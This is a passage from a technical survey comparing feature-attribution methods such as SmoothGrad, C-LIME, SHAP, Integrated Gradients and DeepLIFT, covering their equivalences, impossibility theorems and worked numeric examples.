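E[f′(z)] = ∫ f′(z)·p(z) dz = −∫ f(z)·p′(z) dz = (1/σ²) · ∫ f(z)·(z − x)·p(z) dz = cov(z, f(z)) / σ²

The left side is SmoothGrad's expected score and the right side is C-LIME's.

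SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same scores for the ceiling function (x1 + x2, capped at 1). At (1, 0.5), with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, SmoothGrad's scores are about (0.24, 0.24). For C-LIME, each feature's covariance with the output is about 0.06, and dividing that by the feature's variance of 0.25 also gives about 0.24.

The theorem doesn't extend to LIME itself. LIME's scores for the same input were quite different at every kernel width. LIME removes features and measures something close to contribution, while C-LIME changes them slightly and measures sensitivity. C-LIME's scores also change if its regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared coefficients, because the formula then divides by σ² + λ instead of σ². With λ = 0.25, the scores in the example fall to 0.12.

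Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the function jumps. Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 when its only feature is above 0, and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, with noise of standard deviation 1, SmoothGrad gives a score of 0 because the tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. C-LIME gives about 0.40. The two methods therefore disagree on decision trees and random forests, which people often need a model-agnostic method to explain.

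### Expected scores and actual samples

The theorem describes averages over infinitely many noisy copies. For a finite number, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many copies are enough to bring the scores within a given error of their expected values. Let d be the number of features and δ the acceptable probability of missing that target. With everything else fixed, the sufficient number grows in proportion to:

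- ln(d/δ) for SmoothGrad
- d · ln(d/δ) for C-LIME

With δ = 0.01, going from 10 features to 10,000 doubles SmoothGrad's bound and multiplies C-LIME's by 2,000.

These are upper bounds, so C-LIME might need far fewer copies in practice. But there is still reason to expect a large gap, because one backward pass returns a rate for every feature, while one query returns a single number. A regression with d coefficients and a constant has no unique solution with fewer than d + 1 copies. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, C-LIME therefore needs at least 10,001 queries, unless it adds a restriction such as a penalty.

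Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small neural networks with three data sets: simulated data with 2 features, bankruptcies of Polish companies with 15, and online shopping sessions with 11. The two methods' scores nearly matched with about 100 or more noisy copies, far fewer than the bounds require. SmoothGrad still settled faster, and it gave more similar scores to neighbouring inputs when both methods used the same number of copies. The agreement is good evidence for the theorem, but the tests used at most 15 features, so they provide little evidence about photographs.

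The effect of noise in the experiments also did not match the bounds. C-LIME's bound becomes very large when σ² is close to zero, but in the tests, the two methods converged faster with less noise. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the mismatch.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad's expected scores can't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs if the gradient is bounded. Because of the equivalence, the same guarantee applies to C-LIME. The limit on the change grows with the largest gradient and shrinks as the noise increases, but doesn't depend on the number of features.

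### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues extended the idea to eight methods. In their account, each method approximates the model with a linear function, and the methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss. The neighbourhood is the set of altered inputs on which the linear function should resemble the model, and the loss measures how much the function differs from the model.

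The four query-based methods compare outputs, while the four gradient-based methods use the squared difference between the model's gradient and the linear function's. The table also lists each method's scores for the ceiling function at (1, 0.5), with a reference of (0, 0) where the method needs one.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss compares | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | input plus normal noise | outputs | (0.24, 0.24) |
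| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | gradients | (0.24, 0.24) |
| Gradient | input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | input times a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Gradient times input | input times a random number very close to 1 | gradients | (0, 0) |
| LIME (kernel width 1) | features removed, usually few | outputs | (0.63, 0.13) |
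| KernelSHAP | features removed, with Shapley weights | outputs | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | changes in output | (0.5, 0) |

For the gradient-based methods, the proof is short. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, and the value with the smallest average squared distance from many gradients is their mean. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input gives SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the derivative is with respect to the number that scales the feature, so the gradient is multiplied by xi. This part of the unification is less surprising than it sounds, because any method that averages something also minimises a squared error.

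Eight methods produce six different pairs of scores in the table. Han and colleagues use a "no free lunch" theorem to explain why such differences are unavoidable. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least D. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and build a neighbourhood that includes it.

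For the ceiling function, with both features between 0 and 1, D is 0.25. The linear function 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 + x2) achieves this, and no other linear function does better. An explanation based on the gradient at (1, 0.5) treats the function as constant at 1, which is exact near the input but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). The theorem allows neighbourhoods that extend far from the input, so it doesn't show that an explanation fails nearby. It does mean that there is no best explanation until the user has chosen a neighbourhood.

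To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery, which a method passes if its explanation of a linear model returns the model's coefficients. In the investment example, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return 1.05 and 10. The other five methods fail because they return the contributions, 105,000 and 10,000. The test therefore favours methods that measure sensitivity, and failing it is not an error if the user wants contributions.

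A second example is a more serious problem for methods that remove features. Suppose a model computes sin(π·x) and the input is 1. The output is 0 both at the input and at a replacement value of 0, so removing the feature shows no effect, although the function rises to 1 in between. Han and colleagues recommend these methods for features that are either 0 or 1, because such features have no values in between. They find none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, such as counts.

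They ran three experiments on World Health Organization data on life expectancy (20 features) and data on home equity loans (24 features). In the first, they compared standard software for seven of the methods with versions built from the neighbourhoods and losses in the table, and the scores nearly matched. SmoothGrad's scores were close to the gradient's, while the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were closer to those from LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. The methods therefore grouped by whether they multiply by the input rather than by what access to the model they need.

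The second experiment confirmed the model recovery results. In the third, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added to the features, while the other methods did best when the features were replaced with zero. A test can therefore favour a method because both use the same kind of alteration.

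### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide up the whole change in the output, and game theory connects them. Shapley values raise one feature at a time from its reference value to its actual value and average over all orders. Suppose that each feature instead rises in two equal steps, and the steps can come in any order. For the ceiling function, x1 rises by 0.5 twice and x2 by 0.25 twice:

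| Order of the steps | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x1, x2, x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x1, x2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x1, x2, x2, x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x1, x1, x2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x2, x1, x2, x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x2, x1, x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With one step per feature, the average was (0.75, 0.25), the Shapley values. With two, it already equals the Integrated Gradients scores in this example. In general, as the steps get smaller, a random order keeps the features rising at nearly the same pace, so the path approaches the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows. The limit of the average is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues treats Integrated Gradients as the Aumann-Shapley value and Shapley values as its discrete counterpart.

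Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show when the two differ. They split a prediction into independent effects, which each feature has by itself, and interaction effects, which appear only when several features are present together. In the ceiling example, x1 alone raises the output by 1 and x2 alone raises it by 0.5. Together they raise it by only 1, so the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. Each method gives a feature its own independent effect plus some share of the −0.5:

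| Method | Share for x1 | Share for x2 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Shapley values | −0.25 | −0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.33 | −0.17 | (0.67, 0.33) |

Occlusion counts the interaction twice, so its scores don't add up to 1. Shapley values always divide an interaction equally. For smooth functions, Integrated Gradients divides it according to the power of each feature. For example, if a model computes x1²·x2, Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), while Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2). The two methods agree if the model has no interactions, or if the features in every interaction have equal powers, as in x1·x2.

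Deng, Zou and colleagues also propose three principles: a faithful attribution should leave little of the function unexplained, assign no part of an effect to features that aren't involved in it, and distribute each effect in full. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three. The principles rule out some methods, including occlusion, but give no basis for choosing between two methods that split the same interaction differently.

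The 2023 framework relies on a Taylor expansion, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point. ReLU networks don't have a Taylor expansion at every point, so the theory covers smooth approximations of them. The ceiling function, for example, equals x1 + x2 near (0, 0), so an expansion there predicts an output of 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and misses the ceiling. In tests on a small network with smooth units, the framework reproduced the scores of seven methods to within 3%, but the reference was the input plus random noise. If the noise is small, a simple expansion is much more likely to be accurate than with a distant reference such as a black image.

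### Other attempts at a common framework

The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues describes seven frameworks that rewrite several methods in a common form. Four of them cover methods from both families. Shapley values fit five of the frameworks, and Integrated Gradients fits four. Deng and colleagues take this breadth as a sign of theoretical soundness, but add that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness in practice.

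*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares methods that score input features with methods that score training examples or parts of the network. All three kinds use perturbation, gradients or linear approximation, so a technique that works for one may suggest a new method for another. The paper lists perturbation and gradients as separate techniques, so it doesn't support the claim that they compute the same thing.

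Sarpong and Commey collect known equivalences too, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think disagreements between methods often come from assumptions that users rarely see. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of reasonable requirements.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Stein's lemma also works in the other direction: someone who can only query a model can use it to estimate a gradient. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, turned this into a method called GEEX, which imitates Integrated Gradients. It has four steps:

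1. Pick a random point on the straight line from the reference r to the input x.
2. Add normally distributed noise e to the point and run the model on the result.
3. For each feature i, multiply the output by ei/σ². Averaged over many queries, these products give the average gradient.
4. Multiply the average for each feature by its distance from the reference, xi − ri.

GEEX uses a new point for each query and averages the results, which takes fewer queries than estimating the gradient separately at each of many points. It also uses noise in opposite pairs, which makes the estimate less variable.

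Cai and Wunder present GEEX as complete, given enough queries. More exactly, its scores add up to the change in a blurred version of the function, because the noise averages the output over nearby inputs. For the ceiling function and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected scores are about (0.62, 0.31), which add up to 0.93 instead of 1. Less noise brings the total closer to 1.

Cai and Wunder compared GEEX with other methods by deleting pixels in order of their scores. They replaced each deleted pixel's value with the one from the reference. The results below are the average share of the prediction lost during deletion, so higher is better. All the query-based methods used 5,000 queries, including RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random masks.

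| Method | Access | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| GEEX | queries | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| RISE | queries | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| LIME | queries | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Random order | none | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

GEEX did slightly better than Integrated Gradients on the 784-pixel images of digits and clothing. It fell behind on 299-by-299-pixel photographs because its estimates vary more when there are more features. The gap was much smaller (0.91 against 0.92) when random values replaced the deleted pixels, and GEEX approached Integrated Gradients as the number of queries increased. For the photographs, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This helps reveal the effect of small patterns, but it violates the gradient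 estimate's assumption that the noise is independent.

For images, a gradient-type explanation is therefore still possible with black-box access, as long as the model returns more than a label. It is slower and less precise than with access to the gradients.

### Methods that depend on the network's structure

GEEX can imitate Integrated Gradients because Integrated Gradients depends only on the function that the network computes. This isn't true of DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two networks:

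- Network A computes max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)).
- Network B computes max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)).

Networks A and B always give the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the two inputs scores of (1.5, −0.5) in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B, because the ReLUs inside them change by different amounts.

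A query-based method gets the same outputs from both networks, so it can't reproduce both of DeepLIFT's results, however many queries it makes. Han and colleagues leave DeepLIFT and LRP out of their framework because a method can't be approximating a function if its scores change while the function stays the same.

They also leave out guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Grad-CAM, citing earlier theoretical work that found these methods' scores are independent of the model in important respects. Another problem with Grad-CAM is that it uses the activations of an internal layer, which queries don't reveal.

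Deng, Zou and colleagues include DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM among their fourteen methods, but only by changing what counts as the input. For DeepLIFT, their theorem covers one layer at a time and treats the previous layer's values as the features. For Grad-CAM, the features are the activations of the chosen layer. Someone who can only query the model can't see these internal values, so they can't use the common formula to calculate the scores.

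## The view that methods should be divided by what they measure

For many methods other than DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, access to the model affects how much computation the scores take but not what they mean, so some researchers prefer to sort methods by what the scores measure. The best argument for this comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP share a serious limitation, although Integrated Gradients uses gradients and SHAP needs only queries.

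### Methods that the access line sorts badly

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for decision trees and for groups of trees, such as random forests. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so TreeSHAP doesn't use gradients. It isn't model-agnostic either, because it reads the tests and leaf values of every tree. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the share of coalitions of each size that would reach each branch, so it can process coalitions together instead of one at a time. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is 230,400 units of work, compared with about a billion queries for an exact calculation with 30 features.

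With marginal replacement, TreeSHAP gives the same scores as an exact calculation that only queries the model. It can also approximate conditional replacement by using the number of training examples that went down each branch. The choice of replacement can change the scores, while access to the trees only makes them faster to compute.

Learned masks are another awkward case. In 2017, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed searching for a small part of an image whose removal greatly lowers the prediction. The mask records how much of each pixel to delete, for example by blurring it. The search minimises:

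f(altered image) + λ · (total amount deleted) + μ · (roughness of the mask)

The numbers λ and μ set the penalties for large masks and ragged ones. Like occlusion, the method alters the input and measures the output. But it uses the gradient of this sum to search for a mask, so every step needs a backward pass.

A learned mask can also have the same weakness as gradients, as the ceiling function (x1 + x2, capped at 1) shows. Take the input (1, 0.5), with λ = 0.4 and no penalty for roughness. Deleting both features lowers the sum of the output and the deletion penalty from 1 to 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A gradient search that starts from the unaltered input never finds this mask, because the output is flat there and any deletion increases the penalty.

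Surveys classify these masks differently. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, lists a 2019 version, which fixes the mask's size in advance, among the black-box methods. Sarpong and Commey group masks with occlusion and LIME, and Deng and colleagues put them in a separate family.

### Sorting by removal, by formula and by assumptions

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee define a class of "removal-based explanations", regardless of what access to the model a method needs. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains (such as one prediction or the average error), and how it summarises each feature's influence. The class includes occlusion, LIME, SHAP and learned masks, whether or not the search for a mask uses gradients.

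Deng and colleagues sort by formula instead. Their formula for perturbation methods covers occlusion, Shapley values and RISE:

ai = the sum, over all sets S without i, of wS · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their values. The methods differ in v and in the weights wS. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set that contains every other feature. With three features, Shapley values give weights of 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each of the two single-feature sets and 1/3 to the pair. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, gives each of these four sets a weight of 1/4.

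The same survey splits the gradient-related methods into three main families: those that use the gradient or a modified version of it, those that multiply it by the distance from a reference, and those that pass scores back layer by layer. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore belong to different families, which fits the distinction between sensitivity and contribution.

Sarpong and Commey go further and describe a method by up to five choices:

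| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference | what to compare the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | which route to take from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
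| Conservation rule | which quantity to pass back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Their example is a model that multiplies two features, x1·x2, at the input (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5). With a reference of (1, 0), both give (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the reference. In this example, changing the reference changes the attributions, but switching between the two methods does not, even though they belong to different families.

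Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. They advise taking three steps before reporting a disagreement. The first is to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, the second is to compare their value functions and references, and the third is to measure each method's approximation error. This advice is sensible because a comparison of the plain gradient with KernelSHAP, for example, would fail at the second step.

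However, the five choices overlap. For example, a value function with fixed replacement already contains a reference. A conservation rule makes sense only to someone who can see the network's layers, so this division still depends partly on access to the model. Sarpong and Commey keep access in their taxonomy as one of three ways to classify a method.

### Local methods and complete methods

Bilodeau and colleagues use a simpler division. Local methods describe the model in a small neighbourhood of the input. The other group also takes into account how the model behaves at a reference, which may be far away, and its methods are "complete and linear". Both groups contain a method that needs gradients and one that needs only queries:

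| | Local | Complete and linear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-related | gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| Model-agnostic | LIME | SHAP |

Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the reference may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the scores add up to the output minus the average output over that distribution. Linearity applies to models that are sums of single-feature functions, f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn). It requires each feature's score to equal the score the method would give it if that feature's function were the entire model.

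A method that satisfies completeness can give a score of zero to a feature even when small changes in that feature affect the output. Suppose a model has one feature and computes f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with an input of 1 and a reference of 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0) = 0, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give 0. But the slope at x = 1 is −4, and lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36.

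The score of 0 correctly measures contribution, because moving from 0 to 1 leaves the output where it started. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the score that the model ignores the feature. The model −4x(1 − x) also has a score of 0, although its slope at x = 1 is +4, and so does a model that always outputs 0. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the three models apart.

LIME's place in the table depends on the version. Bilodeau and colleagues define it with normally distributed noise around the input, much like C-LIME, and that version would give −4 in this example. The original LIME removes features, so with 0 as the replacement value it would compare f(1) with f(0) and also give 0.

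### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this problem into a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature changes within a distance δ of its current value. The user sees the scores and applies some rule, which may involve chance, to choose an answer. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose output rises.
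- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose output falls.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. Every rule that ignores the model has a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result also holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "the output stays constant" and "the output changes". It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference distribution has some weight outside the δ-neighbourhood. For SHAP, one training example outside the neighbourhood is enough, and for Integrated Gradients, a black image is usually far enough away. The result also assumes that the possible models include functions that show the behaviour in question near the input and are piecewise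 linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the slope.

The proof constructs two models with the same score and opposite behaviour. For an input of 1, a reference of 0 and δ = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Let model A equal x − 1 between 0.9 and 1.1. Its output rises with x, and it is 0 at the input.
2. Let model B equal 1 − x on the same interval. Its output falls with x, and it is also 0 at the input.
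3. Below 0.9, continue each model with a straight line that reaches 0 at the reference. Model A's line starts at −0.1 and model B's at 0.1.
4. Both models now have a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0. If a rule answers "falls" with probability q when the score is 0, it is right about B with probability q and about A with probability 1 − q, for a total of 1.

Changing the line changes the score without affecting the model near the input. If model A's line ends at −5, its score is 5. The score can therefore take any value, whatever the model does near the input. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but it gives the same scores as SHAP on models that add up separate effects, so the construction applies to it too.

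This result is stronger than the "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues, because the failure occurs right around the input and not in a neighbourhood that may be distant. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements together.

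Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the gradient can reliably show whether very small changes in a feature affect the output, a task on which complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing. How small the changes must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and climb steeply just beyond it. The proof uses a size chosen for each model, although the proposition is worded as if one size would work for all models.

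### Average cases and eight data sets

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the scores are usually right, so Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They calculate that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of these models. Suppose n is 2, the reference values average 0, and their squares average 0.6. The score is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

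The calculation assumes that the reference values average 0, a condition the proposition doesn't include. With a single reference at 0.9, the score is 0.19a − 0.1 and the signs differ only about 1% of the time, because a nearby reference makes the score behave much more like a slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested five methods on neural networks trained on eight data sets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in E. coli, and the age of abalone) and three were collections of small images (digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks per data set and explained 20 test examples for each. To establish the truth, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They used the scores for two tasks:

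- Recourse means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, as a loan applicant might want to know.
- Spurious feature identification means finding out whether the output responds to a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a reference that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, the average value in the tables. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

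The results for tabular data support the division into local and complete methods, because LIME did well alongside the gradient and Integrated Gradients did badly alongside SHAP. However, both tasks concern small changes, so they favour methods that measure sensitivity. A test of how well the scores account for the difference from a reference would favour complete methods. The results for images are harder to interpret because the features were single pixels, and a small change to one pixel hardly affects a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results when they varied features by between 1% and 50% of their range, but with changes below 1%, rounding could leave the computed output unchanged.

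They also criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover this case if a criterion can only be on or off. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can have a Shapley value of zero.

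### Querying the model for a defined task

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then address it directly by running the model on suitable inputs. For example, to find out whether a feature matters near its current value, the user picks random values close to that value, runs the model on each and checks whether the output changes.

This requires some limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose it can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, the range is 0.05 wide, and the user wants to detect any change of 0.01 or more. An output that has moved by 0.01 needs a distance of at least 0.01 to return to its original value, so it must differ from that value on at least a fifth of the range. Each random query then has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and 20 queries miss it at most about 1% of the time.

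The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This approach doesn't need white-box access, but it answers only one question about a few features, whereas an attribution method scores every feature at once.

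### When an explanation narrows down the model

The local methods have a related weakness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with a class of functions that represents what the user knows about the model, such as "a decision tree with at most three levels". They then compare two sets of functions:

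- F_predict contains the functions in the class that give the same prediction at the input.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation there.

An explanation is informative if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict. This complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one picks n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 at random, finds how closely the best function in the set matches the labels, and averages the result over many draws. If the explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the remaining functions can fit arbitrary outputs at other inputs just as well as before.

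Merely ruling out some functions isn't enough. For a decision tree with three levels, a gradient of zero rules out trees that have a boundary exactly at the input. Almost every tree remains, so the explanation is uninformative. Günther and colleagues reach these results for gradients and for SHAP with marginal replacement:

| Explanation | What the user knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
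| Gradient | it is linear, with bounded coefficients | yes |
| Gradient | it is linear except for tiny wiggles | no |
| Gradient | it is differentiable | no |
| Gradient | its gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate | yes |
| Gradient with a stability guarantee | its gradient is bounded | yes |
| SHAP | it is a decision tree of any depth | no |
| SHAP | it is a decision tree of limited depth | yes, if n is large enough |

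For gradients, the proof is that any differentiable function can be bent in a tiny region around the input until it has the required gradient there, without changing the function anywhere else. This works even if the size of the gradient is limited, because the bend can be very small, but a limit on how fast the gradient changes prevents it by ruling out sharp bends.

The function 4x(1 − x) illustrates the difference. At x = 1 its slope is −4, and its slope changes by 8 per unit of x. A user who knows both numbers can conclude that the slope is negative everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With only the −4, the user can't rule out that the function turns upward immediately on either side. A stability guarantee provides the missing information by limiting how much the gradient can vary within a given distance of the input.

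A tree of unlimited depth can fool SHAP, even though SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a much larger area. With marginal replacement, the scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. The tree can fit any sample of other points with tiny leaves that contain no points sharing a feature value with the input, and then adjust the rest of its outputs to produce the required scores. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this for every sample.

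Günther and colleagues prove the same negative result for models that add up one deep tree per feature. This is more surprising, because SHAP works well on such models in the sense that each score is exactly the feature's own effect minus its average effect. The score is correct at the input but does not constrain how the tree behaves at other values of the feature.

Correlated features can make SHAP scores uninformative even for a simple class of models. In one example, two features are always equal, like the sensors in the ice cream shop, and the model is constant within each cell of a known grid. If the user already knows that the model's average output is zero, the SHAP scores add no information about its outputs on real data, because its outputs for impossible combinations of features can be adjusted to produce the required scores.

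These results make it difficult to treat either of Bilodeau and colleagues' groups as the reliable one. The gradient needs a smooth model, while the positive result for trees shows that SHAP can work on a model with jumps if there aren't too many. The two papers also group the methods differently. Günther and colleagues list Integrated Gradients with LIME and SmoothGrad as gradient-based methods, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues group Integrated Gradients with SHAP. But Günther and colleagues analyse only the plain gradient, and they acknowledge that Integrated Gradients might behave differently because its path covers more of the input space.

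### Objections and the limits of worst-case results

One reply to both papers is that they test attribution against the wrong standard. Sarpong and Commey consider it a misreading to treat a score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit. On this view, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are misused, not that their scores are wrong. That seems right, but the misuse is common enough to matter.

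Günther and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a local explanation should give the reason for one decision and need not help anyone reconstruct the model. They answer that every practical method also examines the model at other inputs, so its explanations must depend on how the model behaves there. Still, "uninformative" has a narrow meaning in their paper. SHAP scores, together with the prediction, always reveal the model's average output, even for a deep tree. Their measure treats this as uninformative because an unrestricted tree can have any average and still fit any finite sample.

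Both sets of negative results also cover every function in a very large class, including functions that training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the training data or the learning algorithm might supply enough structure to make the scores useful. Their experiments, on fairly small networks, only partly test this. Their theorem covers SHAP with marginal replacement. They expect a similar result for conditional replacement but haven't proved it.

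Günther and colleagues ran no experiments, and their definition establishes only whether an explanation carries information, not how much. They doubt that current methods are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act, unless developers also disclose that a model is simple or that its explanations are stable. For gradients, the relevant property is low curvature, meaning the gradient changes slowly. Researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so this condition isn't limited to trivial models. Günther and colleagues don't say how low the curvature must be for a gradient to be useful in practice.

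## Do gradient-related methods show how the network computes?

Many different networks can compute the same function, so explaining the function does not necessarily explain the network. Decompositional rule-extraction methods such as KT were meant to explain the network itself, by deriving rules for each unit and then combining them. Gradient-related methods also use the network's units, working backward through them, but several of the best-known ones produce scores that describe only the function.

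### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives equivalent networks the same scores. Networks A and B, the pair that DeepLIFT scored differently, are equivalent in this sense:

- Network A computes max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)).
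- Network B computes max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)).

If x1 is at least 1, then max(0, x1) − 1 equals max(0, x1 − 1), so the networks agree. If x1 is below 1, the quantity inside the outer maximum can't be positive in either network, so both output 0.

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the points (3α, α), where both networks output max(0, 2α − 1). The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of this line and (1, −1) on the second, so it averages (0.5, −0.5). The scores for both networks are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

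DeepLIFT compares the change in each ReLU's output with the change in its input, and these changes differ between the networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at the ReLU for x1 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier at the ReLU for x2 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Multiplier at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Score of x1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x2 | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

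Both pairs of scores are complete. They differ only because network A subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and network B subtracts it before.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. Rates of change multiply correctly through any intermediate steps, so the result doesn't depend on which steps a network uses. DeepLIFT instead multiplies ratios of larger changes. These ratios also multiply correctly in a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel out, but generally not when several signals meet at one unit.

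Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as using a reference, and they report the same two pairs of scores for it. The ε rule, which has no reference, gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it equals gradient times input when the only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. LRP's scores therefore depend on a network's wiring under some rules but not others.

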